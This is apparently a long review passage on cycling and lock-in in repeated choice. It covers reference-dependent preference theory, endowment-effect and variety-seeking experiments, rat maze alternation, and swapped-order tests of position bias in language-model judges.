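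Loss aversion alone rules out a two-cycle in this version. Switching back turns each gain from the first switch into an equal loss, and each loss into an equal gain. For each good that changes, the loss outweighs the gain, so the values of the two switches add up to less than zero. At most one of them can therefore seem worthwhile.

This protection fails with three options. Munro and Sugden give an example with the bundles x = (1, 3), y = (2, 2) and z = (3, 1), where each pair gives the units of good 1 and good 2. The person values changes as follows.

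| Change from the current bundle | Value for good 1 | Value for good 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain of 2 | 13 | 17 |
| Gain of 1 | 12 | 9 |
| Loss of 1 | −13 | −10 |
| Loss of 2 | −14 | −18 |

Every loss in the table outweighs the matching gain. Moving from x to y, the person gains one unit of good 1 and loses one unit of good 2, for a value of 12 − 10 = 2. Moving from y to z involves the same changes and has the same value. Moving from z to x, the person loses two units of good 1 and gains two of good 2, for a value of 17 − 14 = 3. Because each move has a positive value, the person makes all three and returns to x.

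Each step in the opposite direction has a value of −4 or −5. So a tester who offered this person one pair at a time to look for a two-cycle would find only a reluctance to undo the last exchange, as status quo bias predicts. Offering all three bundles in every round would not stop the loop either, because the next bundle in the loop always has the highest value.

The loop depends on *diminishing sensitivity* to losses, which means each further unit lost hurts less than the one before. Gaining two units of good 1 separately has a value of 24, but losing both at once has a value of only −14, because the second lost unit adds just 1 to the pain. If it added more than 4, the move from z to x would have a negative value and the person would stop at z.

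Loops are impossible if the value functions are *concave*, meaning that further losses never hurt less and further gains never please more. Over a complete loop, the changes in each good sum to zero, so the average change is zero. With concave value functions, the average value of several changes can't exceed the value of their average, which here is zero. The total value over the loop is therefore at most zero, so the person cannot gain at every step. Munro and Sugden note that strictly concave value functions satisfy their own conditions for the same kind of preferences.

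The most important of those conditions is *weak acyclicity*, which says that if a series of exchanges the person willingly makes leads from x to y, the person must not strictly prefer x to y when y is the current option. Munro and Sugden defend it partly with the *money pump* argument, in which a trader could keep collecting a small fee for every step of a cycle. They also point to people's psychological tendency to prefer what they already have, and note that a two-step cycle is "the exact opposite" of that tendency.

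The psychological argument is good for two-cycles in people who resist change, but weaker for longer cycles, since the person in the three-bundle example resists undoing every exchange and still cycles. It gives no support for an agent with a change bias, because it assumes a reluctance to move. Munro and Sugden say they know of no evidence of such cycles among consumers, but trading costs might hide some of them. In the example, a cost worth 2.5 per exchange would block the moves from x and from y, and the person would settle on one of those two bundles.

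### A choice that is best when viewed from itself

Munro and Sugden call a bundle a *reflexive optimum* if it is the best available bundle when it is the current one, which makes it a fixed point of the update map. Lock-in between two options means that both are reflexive optima, and in a two-cycle neither is.

When people can divide goods as finely as they like, at least one reflexive optimum must exist. Munro and Sugden assume that small changes in the current bundle cause only small changes in the ranking, and that each ranking has a single best bundle. The update map is then continuous, so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees a fixed point, which is a reflexive optimum.

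But a person may never reach a choice that lasts, even when one exists. For example, someone might divide 10 hours between two hobbies and, after spending t hours on one, prefer to spend 10 − t hours on it next time. An even split would last, but if they start with 2 hours, they go on to 8, then 2, then 8. When the choice is between `var` and the written-out type, there is no halfway version to settle on.

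Weak acyclicity rules out that kind of alternation. Munro and Sugden prove (Result 3) that, under their conditions, a person who keeps making worthwhile exchanges gets ever closer to the set of reflexive optima. Each exchange must be an improvement as seen from the current bundle, and the improvements may not shrink toward zero while large ones remain available.

The proof tracks the set of bundles that the person could still reach through willing exchanges. Each exchange permanently removes from this set the bundles that were acceptable before the exchange but contain less of everything than the new bundle. If the person could get back to one of them, they would strictly prefer the bundle they had just given up, which would violate weak acyclicity. The set can't keep shrinking by substantial amounts forever, so the improvements must eventually become tiny, and the second requirement implies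 that the opportunities for improvement must too.

Munro and Sugden point out that a person who gets close to the set of reflexive optima may still not settle down, because they could move round a cycle that always passes near some reflexive optimum without approaching any particular one. Their Result 4 rules this out with a stricter condition, which forbids even a long trip that ends very near its starting point. Under that condition, the person converges to one reflexive optimum. If there are several, it may not be the best, and which one the person reaches may depend on where they began.

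### Ruling out return by fixing part of the ranking

Other conditions prevent cycles by requiring preferences to agree more closely across different current options. Sagi (2006), in *Anchored preference relations*, proposes a "no-regret" condition, which Apesteguia and Ballester restate formally. If x is at least as good as y when y is current, then x must be at least as good as y whatever is current, and the same must hold for strict preference.

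This condition rules out loops. Suppose the person willingly moves from x to y and then strictly prefers z to y. When z is current, the person must still strictly prefer z to y and consider y at least as good as x, so they do not want to go back to x. The three-bundle example violates the condition because the person prefers y to x when x is current, but when z is current, x has a value of 3 and y a value of −4.

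Sagi finds that a surprising number of theories violate no-regret. They include cumulative prospect theory, Tversky and Kahneman's later account of choice under risk, and any theory in which people can always be made slightly better off and all the indifference surfaces (sets of bundles that a person ranks equally) are smooth. No-regret is sufficient but not necessary to prevent cycles, so a theory that violates it may not predict them. For example, Munro and Sugden construct a family of preferences that depend on the current bundle and have smooth indifference surfaces, and show that these preferences satisfy weak acyclicity.

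In *A Canonical Model of Choice with Initial Endowments*, Masatlioglu and Ok (2013) instead use a single measure of value throughout. When there is no current option, the agent picks the available option with the highest value. When x is the current option, the agent first discards every option outside an acceptable set that depends on x, then picks the highest-valued option that remains. Status quo bias is therefore a constraint on an agent that otherwise maximises value as usual. If the acceptable set contains only x, the agent always keeps x, however good the alternatives are.

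This model has no strict cycles. The current option always belongs to its own acceptable set, so the agent leaves it only for something at least as valuable. Value therefore never falls along a chain of choices, and after one strict improvement the agent cannot return to where it was. This holds whatever else the acceptable sets contain. The model therefore can't describe an agent with a change bias strong enough to cycle, because the constraint can rule out a proposal but never the current option.

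With a finite number of options and the stronger status quo axiom, the model's agent judges options on several criteria. The agent considers only options that are at least as good as the current one on every criterion and picks the one with the highest total. Suppose a reviewer scores brevity and explicitness. `var` scores higher on brevity and the written-out type scores higher on explicitness, so neither can replace the other and every file keeps what it has. The rule stops the switching, but it produces lock-in even when one version has a clearly higher total.

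Masatlioglu and Ok also show that a loss-averse person may choose an option and then give it up once it is the current option. In their example, a person with nothing chooses between a mug plus 100 dollars and 103 dollars alone. Under the theory, the two bundles have values of about 40.8 and 40.76, so the person takes the mug and 100 dollars. That bundle then becomes the reference point, and the person may exchange it for 103 dollars. Losing the mug lowers the value by 2, but the extra 3 dollars add about 2.4, because 3 dollars count for more as a separate gain than on top of 100. The person therefore gives up the mug for the extra 3 dollars.

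This is a reversal without new information, but it does not begin a two-cycle. Going back would mean gaining a mug worth 1 and losing 3 dollars, a loss valued at about −4.8. Loss aversion is therefore compatible with a single reversal but not with a two-cycle.

### What changes if the chooser can see ahead

Apesteguia and Ballester, like Munro and Sugden, assume that the chooser ignores how the current choice will change their later ranking of the options. This assumption has some support from experiments, cited by Munro and Sugden, in which people failed to predict how owning something would change their preferences. It fits a language model that is given only the current file even better, because the prompt may not indicate that there will be another round.

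Foresight can break a loop without changing any of the rankings. Suppose the person in the three-bundle example starts at x, cares only about the final bundle, and knows that three offers will come: y for x, then z for y, then x for z. They can work out that they would accept x at z, so accepting z at y would leave them with x. Judged from y, x is worth −4, so they would refuse z. Accepting y at x therefore leaves them with y, which is worth 2 judged from x, so they accept. The person makes one exchange and stops, while somebody without foresight makes three and ends up back at x.

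The same reasoning applies to an agent with a change bias that faces a known number of offers to switch, each with a small fee. The agent will accept the last offer whichever option it has. If it switched earlier, it would only end up paying to switch back, so it waits and switches once, in the final round. Foresight prevents the back-and-forth switching, but the agent still leaves the better option if it started there.

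The result is different if every round counts and the agent actually enjoys change, because planning ahead can then lead it to alternate. Suppose A is worth 1 per round, B is worth 0, and switching adds 0.8 in that round. An agent that looks only one round ahead stays with A, because 1 is more than 0.8. An agent that plans further ahead should alternate, because that gives 0.8 in one round and 1.8 in the next, an average of 1.3. Without switching costs, a patient planner alternates whenever the bonus exceeds half the value gap, whereas the short-sighted agent needs a bonus larger than the whole gap.

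Day (1986), in *A Note on Endogenous Preferences and Adaptive Economizing*, claims that cyclic choices can be optimal over time when preferences depend on experience. In one of his models, a consumer divides income between two goods, and consuming a lot of one reduces the desire for it next time. If s is the share spent on that good, the next share is r × s × (1 − s), where r rises with the square of income. With r = 2.5, the share settles at 60%. With r = 3.2, it eventually alternates between about 51% and 80%. When r is above roughly 3.57, the share may follow a longer cycle or never repeat.

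This consumer doesn't look ahead, but Day argues that foresight need not remove such variety. He rejects "out of hand" the idea that preferences are free of cycles, because he considers variety so common in human life. He also doubts that people could calculate the best plan, because each choice affects so many later preferences. His argument makes it harder to call every two-cycle a mistake, since a person who eats fish and meat on alternate days may like variety. A taste for variety doesn't justify a reviewer's back-and-forth edits to a line of code, unless somebody enjoys the change itself.

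Foresight also weakens lock-in. Suppose A is worth 0 and B is worth 1, but the current option gains an extra 2 from attachment. Someone who has A and considers only the next round stays, because A is worth 2 to them and B only 1. If they know the attachment will move to B after one round, they can expect switching to lose them 1 in the first round and gain them 1 in every later round. They come out ahead if at least three rounds remain, counting the one in which they switch.

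That calculation measures the value of being attached to A and the value of being attached to B on the same scale. Von Weizsäcker (2013), in *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, asks which option is "really" better when a person would prefer A after getting used to A and B after getting used to B. He assumes that people prefer a series of improvements to staying where they started, even when they know their preferences will change along the way. This assumption helps to judge a path that leads somewhere new, but a person who would be content with either A or B must still decide which of their two rankings should count, even if they predict both correctly.

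## Experiments on people and animals: keeping, switching and side habits

An experimenter can look for lock-in with a single choice per person. The experimenter gives some people option A and others option B, then offers to swap each person's option for the other one. If the starting option has no influence, both groups will end up with the same mix of A and B.

### Mugs and chocolate

In *The Endowment Effect and Evidence of Nonreversible Indifference Curves*, Knetsch (1989) gave coffee mugs to 76 students at the University of Victoria, who kept them at hand while they filled in a short questionnaire. He then showed them a large Swiss chocolate bar and offered to exchange one for the mug. Anyone who wanted to trade held up a piece of coloured paper, and an experimenter made the swap on the spot. A second group of 87 started with the chocolate and could trade it for a mug. A third group of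 55 started with neither and chose one of the two. The mugs sold for $4.95 and the chocolate for around $6.

| Starting point | Chose the mug | Chose the chocolate |
|---|---|---|
| Mug | 89% | 11% |
| Chocolate | 10% | 90% |
| Neither | 56% | 44% |

If half the people start with each good and the starting good doesn't affect their choice, half should trade, however popular each good is. *The Endowment Effect*, a review by Ericson and Fuster (2013), gives the example of a group in which 80% prefer the mug to the chocolate. In that group, 80% of those given chocolate would trade, as would 20% of those given mugs, for an average of 50%. In Knetsch's two groups, about 17 of the 163 students traded, compared with about 82 expected from the third group's preferences.

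The groups contained different people, but if their tastes were alike, the figures limit how common each update map can be. Since 89% would keep a mug and 90% would keep chocolate, at least 79% would keep whichever they were given, which is lock-in. At most 10% would trade away whichever they were given, as a two-cycle requires, and that share could be zero because the students who traded may have strongly preferred the other good.

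However, each student made only one decision, starting from a good that Knetsch had assigned, so the experiment does not show how people choose repeatedly. A student who swapped a mug for chocolate might have wanted the mug back a week later, and one who kept the mug might have tired of it. The result implies lock-in over many rounds only if people keep responding to their current option as they did the first time.

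If all the students followed one rule, the results would correspond to a status quo bonus of about 2.1 in the logistic model. Ericson and Fuster point out that a small change in preferences can shift many choices when people are nearly indifferent, so even a bonus this large could reflect a small change. Knetsch's second test gives a rough size in money. He gave 41 students two small chocolate bars each and asked for the lowest price they would accept, and gave 39 others two dollars and asked how many bars they would want in return. On average, the students who started with chocolate valued a bar at about $1.83, and those who started with money valued it at about $0.90.

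### Status quo labels and a person's own last choice

A status quo can also exist only in the wording of a question. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave 486 students a questionnaire about imaginary decisions, such as how to invest an inheritance. In the neutral version, the money arrived as cash. In other versions, most of it was already in one of the investments on offer, and the student could leave it there or move it. Each student saw only one version of each question.

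Across all the questions, an option's share of the choices when it was the status quo was roughly 0.17 plus 0.83 times its share in the neutral version. If two options were equally popular in the neutral version, making one the status quo would raise its share to about 59%. That is a bonus of less than 0.4 in the logistic model, far below the figure for Knetsch's mugs. The students had nothing to give up, and many did not notice that the questions described one option as the status quo.

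In the status quo versions, the status quo option was always listed first, so a preference for the first option would have looked like a preference for the status quo. Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of the questions with 311 and then 316 people in the United States and put the options in random order. They still found the bias in three of the four questions, so position can't fully explain it.

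The exception was a question about the colour of a new car. The original study found a clear effect, but the replication found little or none. Xiao and colleagues suggest that changing the colour costs nothing and the result is certain, whereas someone asked about changing jobs may imagine the trouble of moving even if the question doesn't mention it. If so, part of the apparent bias in the other questions is a sensible allowance for the expense and trouble of changing. An option's first place on the list may also have contributed to the original result for cars, though neither study tested that directly.

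One part of the 1988 questionnaire comes closer to repeated choice. The students chose how many aircraft an airline should lease for the coming year. They were then reminded of their choice and asked to decide again for the following year, with a different economic forecast and no cost for switching. In the version with two options, 79% of those who saw a good forecast and then a bad one kept their first choice, as did 86% of those who saw them in the opposite order.

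Samuelson and Zeckhauser warn that keeping the same choice is not in itself evidence of bias, since a student might think a large fleet is best under any forecast. Their test therefore compares people who face the same forecast with and without an earlier choice. In the version that showed the effect most clearly, 87% of students chose a large fleet when the good forecast came first, but only 66% did when it followed a bad one, because many stayed close to the small fleet they had already chosen. The difference was not statistically significant in the version with two options, and in another version it went slightly in the opposite direction. Each student made only two decisions, so the test could reveal a single reversal but not a two-cycle.

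Records of real decisions cover more rounds. Each year, university staff in the United States could change how they divided their pension contributions between two funds, at no cost. In a survey by the pension provider, 28% had ever done so and only 8% more than once, although members had belonged for 12 years on average. At most 8% could therefore have returned to a division they had left. At Harvard, about 3% of employees changed their health plan each year. Strong and stable preferences could also explain such rare switching, so Samuelson and Zeckhauser compared long-standing health plan members with new members of the same age. Among people aged 32 to 41, 33% of long-standing members had the old standard plan, but only 12% of new members chose it.

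### Failing to foresee attachment

People might avoid lock-in if they knew in advance that they would become attached to whatever they chose. Loewenstein and Adler (1995), in *A Bias in the Prediction of Tastes*, tested whether people foresee this attachment. They showed students a mug and asked some of them to imagine owning it and state the lowest price at which they would sell it. A few minutes later, everyone received a mug and a real chance to sell it. At Carnegie Mellon University, the students who had made predictions expected to ask for $3.73 on average but asked for $5.40. At the University of Pittsburgh, the figures were $3.27 and $4.56.

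Those predictions had no financial consequences, so a second experiment used binding prices. Fifty-three people set the price at which they would sell a mug if they won it in an upcoming coin toss. They asked for $4.16 on average, while people who already had a mug asked for $5.96. People without a mug, who were choosing between a mug and money, valued it at $4.05. The people waiting for the coin toss therefore failed to anticipate 94% of the difference that ownership makes.

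This supports the assumption in much of the theory of reference points that people ignore how a choice will change their later preferences. It also means someone may accept a free trial thinking they can always return the product, then find they don't want to.

Loewenstein and Adler were surprised that people had not learned to expect this attachment from a lifetime of acquiring things. They suggest that people notice it only when they are about to lose something, which seldom happens just after they get it. In an unpublished experiment they describe, people who received an object were reluctant to exchange it but did not rank it any higher among other objects than before, so a ranking alone would have shown no bias.

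### How much the procedure contributes

The economists Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler argued that much of this evidence reflects how experimenters run their tests. Sellers may ask for too much because they misunderstand the pricing rules and treat the question as the start of a negotiation. In *The Willingness to Pay* (2011), a reply to critics, Plott and Zeiler maintain that the gap between buying and selling prices "can be turned on and off" with procedures that control for such misconceptions.

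As a precaution in his test with money, Knetsch first gave each group a practice question with a known best answer and stopped the experiment if more than a quarter got it wrong, which happened in four groups. The exchange of mugs for chocolate involved no prices, so confusion about pricing can't explain its result. But a student might have taken the gift as a hint about which item was better, or felt awkward about holding up a paper in front of the class.

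Knetsch and Wong (2009), in *The endowment effect and the reference state*, accept that the endowment effect can disappear, but argue that the procedures that remove it weaken people's sense of what they currently have. They also argue that these conditions are a poor match for most real decisions. On this view, a careful procedure may remove the cause of the bias along with the confusion.

A large field experiment in Germany is a good test of the dispute because it used the procedures Plott and Zeiler had recommended. In *The Endowment Effect in the General Population*, Fehr and Kübler (2022) added an exchange to a national household survey. Interviewers showed people a towel and a notebook of equal value, gave them one at random, and offered a swap at the end. Of about 2,800 people, 32% traded, whereas standard theory predicts that half would. Of those who started with the towel, 38% traded,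 compared with 28% of those who started with the notebook.

The effect therefore remains once the criticism is addressed, but it is weaker. By the same calculation as for the mugs, at least 34% of people would keep either item, compared with 79% in Knetsch's experiment, and the status quo bonus is about 0.7 instead of 2.1. The procedure may not explain all of that difference, because the towels and notebooks were different goods given to different people.

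The cause is less certain than the effect. Fehr and Kübler found no link between keeping the item and loss aversion, measured with imaginary gambles. Telling people in advance that they could trade made no difference, which counts against the theory that people measure gains and losses from what they expect to have. Heffetz and List (2011), in *Is the Endowment Effect a Reference Effect?*, had already varied only people's chances of ending up with a mug or a pen, and found no sign that expectations alone could reproduce Knetsch's result.

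Loss aversion can also produce switching, depending on the reference point. Ericson and Fuster show that a person who owns a mug but measures gains and losses relative to having a pen will sometimes give up the mug even if they like it better. They call this an "anti-endowment effect". Suppose the mug is worth 10 and the pen 8, losses count double, and gains and losses are added to the value of the item itself. Keeping the mug is then worth 10 + 10 − 16 = 4, and the pen is worth 8, so the person trades. If their reference point is always the last thing they gave up, it now becomes the mug. Keeping the pen is worth 8 + 8 − 20 = −4 and the mug is worth 10, so they trade back, producing a two-cycle. This requires the reference point to lag a round behind, but experiments with mugs suggest that people become attached to a new possession within minutes.

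### Variety seeking in consumers

Shoppers switch between products for the sake of change, which marketing researchers call *variety seeking*. Special offers and empty shelves also make people switch, so purchase records are weak evidence of variety seeking and experiments are more informative.

In 1990 the marketing researcher Itamar Simonson reported an experiment in which students chose one of six snacks for each of three weekly classes. When they chose all three snacks in advance, 64% picked three different ones. When they chose one snack at each class, only 9% did. Random picks would have produced three different snacks 56% of the time, so the students who chose week by week repeated snacks more often than chance would predict.

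Daniel Read and George Loewenstein found a similar contrast among children collecting sweets at Halloween. Children who could take two chocolate bars at one house all took one of each kind. When two neighbouring houses each offered a single bar from the same two kinds, 48% of the children chose a different kind at the second house, which is about what random choice would produce and far from regular alternation. Many people want variety when they plan several choices together, but such a plan is a single decision and gives little evidence of what they will do when they face the same choice again.

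### Alternation and side habits in rats

Rats alternate much more reliably. In the standard test, an experimenter puts a rat at the foot of a T-shaped maze, lets it enter the left or right arm, and then returns it to the start for another run. Healthy rats commonly enter the other arm on about three quarters or more of second runs, compared with 50% by chance, even when neither arm contains food. Psychologists call this *spontaneous alternation*.

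To alternate, a rat needs some trace of where it went last time. Alternation falls towards 50% if the delay between runs is long enough, and damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory, has a similar effect. The trace may also be the rat's own scent, which it can detect in an arm it has visited. In that case the rat's last choice has changed how the options are presented, much as an accepted edit changes a file. Cleaning the maze between runs removes the scent, so any alternation that remains must depend on something else, such as memory.

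Rats that switch arms in a maze could be alternating between places or between turns. In 1952 the psychologist K. C. Montgomery tested this with a cross-shaped maze, in which rats could start from either end of the stem. A rat that turned right into the east arm from one end would have to turn right again to reach the west arm from the other. The rats tended to alternate between places, even when that meant repeating the same turn.

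An experiment William Dember reported in 1956 comes closest to showing a change bias. Rats looked through glass at a black arm and a white arm but could not enter either. Dember then made both arms the same colour and removed the glass. Most of the rats entered the arm whose colour had changed. They had not been in either arm before, so they were not avoiding the last one they had visited.

Some animals instead have a *side habit* and enter the same arm on every run, whatever they did before. This is a positional bias under a fixed presentation. The experimenter can distinguish it from a tendency to repeat the last choice by blocking one arm on the first run, which forces the rat into the other, and opening both on the second. The four possible patterns match the four update maps.

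| Animal | Free choice after a forced left | Free choice after a forced right |
|---|---|---|
| Alternates | right | left |
| Repeats the last arm | left | right |
| Habit of going right | right | right |
| Habit of going left | left | left |

Both columns are necessary because, after a forced left turn, a rat with a habit of going right makes the same choice as one that alternates. Knetsch's experiment has the same structure. Giving somebody a mug is a forced first choice, and he needed both starting points to rule out a general preference for mugs.

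Alternation scores can mislead in the same ways as the switching rate in a review log. A rat that goes right on 80% of runs, with no memory of earlier runs, scores only 32%. A group in which half the rats alternate perfectly and half always go right averages 50%.

Even a strong tendency to alternate is not a strict two-cycle. A rat that switches with probability 0.8 on every run has only about an 11% chance of switching ten times in a row.

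### When alternation makes sense

A rat that has just eaten the food in one arm of a maze has a good reason to try the other. Suppose each arm holds one pellet and takes two runs to refill. A rat that alternates finds food on every run, while one that always goes right finds it on every other run. Each choice changes what the options are worth, so switching doesn't show that the rat is inconsistent.

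*Satiation*, the loss of appetite for something recently consumed, works the same way. Suppose a person values fish at 10 and meat at 8, but each is worth 4 less if they had it the day before. After fish, meat is worth 8 and fish only 6. After meat, fish is worth 10 and meat only 4. The person alternates and gets 9 per meal on average, compared with 6 from eating fish every day.

Exploration can justify switching even when nothing has been used up. An animal that has seen only one arm may find food, a mate or an exit in the other, and conditions in an arm may have changed since its last visit. The value of looking again depends on how quickly things change. In a maze where nothing changes, an animal that alternates out of curiosity should alternate less as it gets to know both arms. If an experimenter refills each arm right after every visit and a hungry rat still alternates after many runs,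 depleted food can't be the reason.

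## Swapped-order tests of language models

An experimenter can test whether a language model habitually favors one side by showing it the same two options in two separate calls, with the order reversed in the second. If the model picks a different option the second time, that is an order flip.

*The Order Effect* (Guan, Roosta and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example. The researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4o mini about a son who could build a Lego castle and a daughter who could design a garden to go with it, then asked which child was smarter. The model chose the son when "my son" was the first answer option and the daughter when "my daughter" was. The researchers sent the two questions in parallel while logged out, so neither answer could influence the other.

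One such flip could be chance, so a careful tester also repeats some questions unchanged. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), which tested a decision model called JEV, repeated 493 pairs and got the same winner 98.6% of the time. Swapping the order changed the winner in 8.8% of pairs in one study and 8.5% in another, so most of those flips came from the order. *Judging the Judges* (2024) likewise found that models that compare answers give much the same verdict each time they see the same prompt, and concluded that their positional bias is not random variation.

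### First-place share and order-flip rate

Testers report two main figures. The *first-place share* is the proportion of picks that go to the option presented first. The *order-flip rate* is the proportion of pairs in which the chosen option changes after the swap.

| What the model does | First-place share | Order-flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks the option shown first | 100% | 100% |
| Picks the first place on half the pairs and the second place on the rest | 50% | 100% |
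| Always picks the better option | 50% | 0% |
| Picks at random every time | 50% | 50% |

Let f be the share of pairs in which the model picks the first-listed option both times, and s the share in which it picks the second-listed option both times. The flip rate is f + s, and the first-place share is ½ + (f − s)/2. The first-place share is therefore 50% whenever f and s are equal, whatever the flip rate. A tester who has both figures can work out f and s.

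The first-place reviewer (the model in the first row) has a flip rate of 100%, the worst possible score, but it would never reverse its choice in a tool that keeps the order fixed.

### Mazur's paired stories

Lech Mazur (2026) noticed that GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, kept favouring one position when he asked it to compare things in ordinary use, so he built a benchmark to test for this. Each model rates two lightly edited versions of the same short story from 1 to 7 and either picks the better one or declines to choose, then does the same with the order swapped. *Ingest*, a catalogue entry for the published data, lists 193 story pairs, 386 prompts and 10,422 answers, which fits 27 models answering every prompt once.

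GPT-5.4, set to high reasoning, did worst, changing its choice in 66% of the pairs it decided. In the "midnight bakery" case, for example, it answered "1" to both prompts and so chose a different story each time.

The median model flipped in 45% of pairs, while a model picking at random would flip in 50%. Mazur seems to have asked for only one answer per prompt, so we can't tell from the flip rate how much was due to order and how much to chance. The first-place share, which averaged 63% across the models, is better evidence of bias. The story shown first was also rated 0.26 points higher on average. Mistral Large 3 was the main exception and gave higher ratings to the story shown second.

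The option to decline complicates comparisons between models, because a model that declines whenever two stories are close will look more consistent than one that tries to answer. Xiaomi's MiMo V2 Pro had the lowest flip rate, 20%, but gave a usable pair of verdicts in only 55% of cases. Mazur considers the results for ByteDance's Seed2.0 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 the cleanest because those models flipped relatively little and still decided most cases.

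Some later models still have the problem. Yazan (2026), in *The Assistant's Ideal Self*, asked four models which of two qualities, such as honesty or pride, a future update should improve. He showed all 496 pairs in both orders, using eight wordings of the question.

| Model | Position bias (0 = none, 1 = always the same place) | Order-flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 0.07 | 18.8% |
| Gemma4-31B | 0.11 | 19.8% |
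| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.36 | 43.8% |
| Claude-Sonnet-5 | 0.45 | 46.2% |

For Claude-Sonnet-5 the two figures are nearly equal, which suggests that almost all its flips favored the same position. GPT-5.6-Terra's flips apparently were split between the two positions and largely cancelled out. The drop from GPT-5.4's 66% to 18.8% doesn't show progress, because Yazan turned reasoning off and his pairs differ much more than two edits of one story do.

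### A favoured place that depends on quality

The position a model favours can depend on how good the options are. In *Fragile Preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) had models compare CVs for four professions, including mechanical engineer and journalist, in four tiers of quality. Both CVs in a pair came from the same tier, and the researchers chose pairs in which neither CV won consistently. They also swapped the applicants' names between the CVs, so that a preference for a name would not be mistaken for a preference for a CV. Each model made 768 comparisons at each temperature. At temperature 1, the models picked the first CV at the following rates.

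| Tier | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3 Haiku | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 100% | 63% | 82% |
| Good | 23% | 11% | 83% |
| Mediocre | 3% | 1% | 8% |
| Weak | 0% | 0% | 0% |

All three models favoured the first CV when both were excellent and the second when both were poor, though they switched at different levels of quality. The researchers found a similar pattern when they asked models which of two colours was better for a child's room. Claude 4 Sonnet, a larger model, picked the first of two attractive blues 91% of the time, but the first of two near-blacks only 2% of the time.

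Averaging over all the tiers would hide much of this. GPT-4o-mini chooses the first CV about 32% of the time overall, which looks like a moderate preference for the second, but within each of three of the four tiers it almost always chooses the same position.

The pattern resembles a rule that Salant and Rubinstein borrow from Herbert Simon, in which an agent choosing from a list takes the first option above some threshold or, if there is none, the last option. Yin and colleagues similarly suggest that a model may compare each option with a standard absorbed from its training data, then exaggerate the merits of options above that standard and the faults of those below it. Neither account fits choices among three options very well. GPT-4o-mini took the middle of three plain colours 83% of the time, and the researchers say they have no clear explanation for this.

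When the options in a repeated choice stay in a fixed order, a bias that depends on quality still gives a steady answer, although the favoured position differs from one question to another. If a tool instead always prints the current version first and the proposal second, the same bias can produce lock-in on good work and a two-cycle on poor work. For example, if GPT-4o-mini chose at the rates in the table, it would keep whichever of two excellent versions was current. With two mediocre versions, it would accept the proposal in 97% of rounds, and the chance of ten switches in a row would be about 74%.

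Changing poor text and leaving good text alone would work as a stopping rule if each proposal were a new attempt that might be better. When the proposal is the version the model last replaced, the model endlessly switches poor text between the same two versions without improving it. If a tool printed the proposal first, the model would instead keep changing excellent text and never change poor text.

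### The direction is hard to predict

Other tests measure accuracy instead of flips. Guan and colleagues gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini five tasks with known answers, first in the original order and then shuffled. In one task, the models had to say which of two answers a person would prefer. GPT-4o's score fell from 0.53 to 0.50 and GPT-4o mini's from 0.56 to 0.51. On multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, GPT-4o scored 0.83 both times.

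An unchanged score doesn't prove that the order had no influence. If shuffling turns 10% of the answers from right to wrong and another 10% from wrong to right, the score stays the same although a fifth of the answers have changed. Shuffling also nearly always lowered accuracy, which is odd because, when the right answers are spread evenly, a simple preference for one position should help about as often as it harms. Guan and colleagues suggest that the models may have met some of the questions in training, in the original order. Accuracy could then drop because the shuffled questions no longer match the memorised text, a problem that would not matter to a reviewer reading new code.

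Political questions have no right answer to score. In *Are LLMs ready for HARDCHOICES?*, Nikolaev (2026) asked models about issues that divide people of the same political camp, such as whether to keep nuclear power or legalise sex work. The models answered on a five-point scale from support for one stance to support for the other. They were often incoherent, but on the issues where they did take a stance, they agreed with one another to a remarkable degree.

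The models Mazur tested mostly favoured the first option, while those tested by Yin and colleagues favoured either the first or the second, depending on quality. Even a single model may not always lean the same way. JEV favoured the second option in one study and leaned very little in the other, although its flip rate was nearly the same in both.

Reasoning can also reverse a model's position bias. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) had models choose between a stereotyped sentence and an alternative. With reasoning off, one model chose the stereotyped sentence 35% of the time when it came first and 94% when it came second. With reasoning on, the same model favored whichever sentence came first.

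Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked four small models to explain their reasoning before choosing between two investments. With reasoning, the first-place bonus rose from 0.17 to 2.63 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.72 to 2.13 for Gemma 2. For Qwen 3 8B it fell from 0.30 to −1.14, a preference for the second place. The models also responded more strongly to the investments themselves, but in each case the position bonus grew in size by a larger factor. These are small models, and a newer one might overcome the bias by reasoning, but GPT-5.4's result with high reasoning is not encouraging.

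Swapping the order of options can leave it unclear whether a model is biased toward a position or a label. If a prompt labels its options A and B, swapping the texts leaves the letter A at the top, so a bias toward the letter gives the same results as a bias toward the position. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites evidence that the letter often matters more. A tester can separate the two biases by moving the letters independently of the positions. Yes-or-no questions have a similar problem because the verdict, the word "yes" and its position all change together, so Huang (2026) varies them separately in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*. A bias measured with lettered options may therefore not carry over to a working tool whose prompt identifies the same options by file name.

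### What averaging over both orders repairs

The usual remedy, asking in both orders and combining the answers, has the advantage of working whichever place the model favours.

Testers disagree about what to do when the two verdicts conflict. Yazan gives each option half a win. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) picks one of the two at random. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) lists such pairs separately, on the grounds that a reversed verdict marks a comparison the model cannot resolve and that averaging would hide this.

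The choice between these rules makes little difference to who wins a single tournament on average, but it matters a great deal in repeated choice. A tool that settled conflicts at random each time would switch in about half the rounds, which is worse than the steady answer the biased model would have given in a fixed order. Keeping the current option whenever the verdicts conflict would stop the switching but cause lock-in on those pairs.

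Averaging also understates the preference. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalysed tests in which models chose between texts written by people and by models. Across 27 runs, position decided between 8% and 84% of the items, with a median of 40%. When Llama 3.1 70B judged product descriptions it had written, position decided 72% of the items. The model chose its own text in 83% of the items that position did not decide, but in only 63% of all trials.

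Averages alone may make a model seem barely sensitive to quality when it is sensitive but also has a position bias. Liu and colleagues show that ignoring this bias can change a ranking. On MT-Bench, a set of questions for comparing chatbots, their analysis ranked claude-v1 first when it ignored position, but GPT-4 first when it included a term for position. Human votes also put GPT-4 first.

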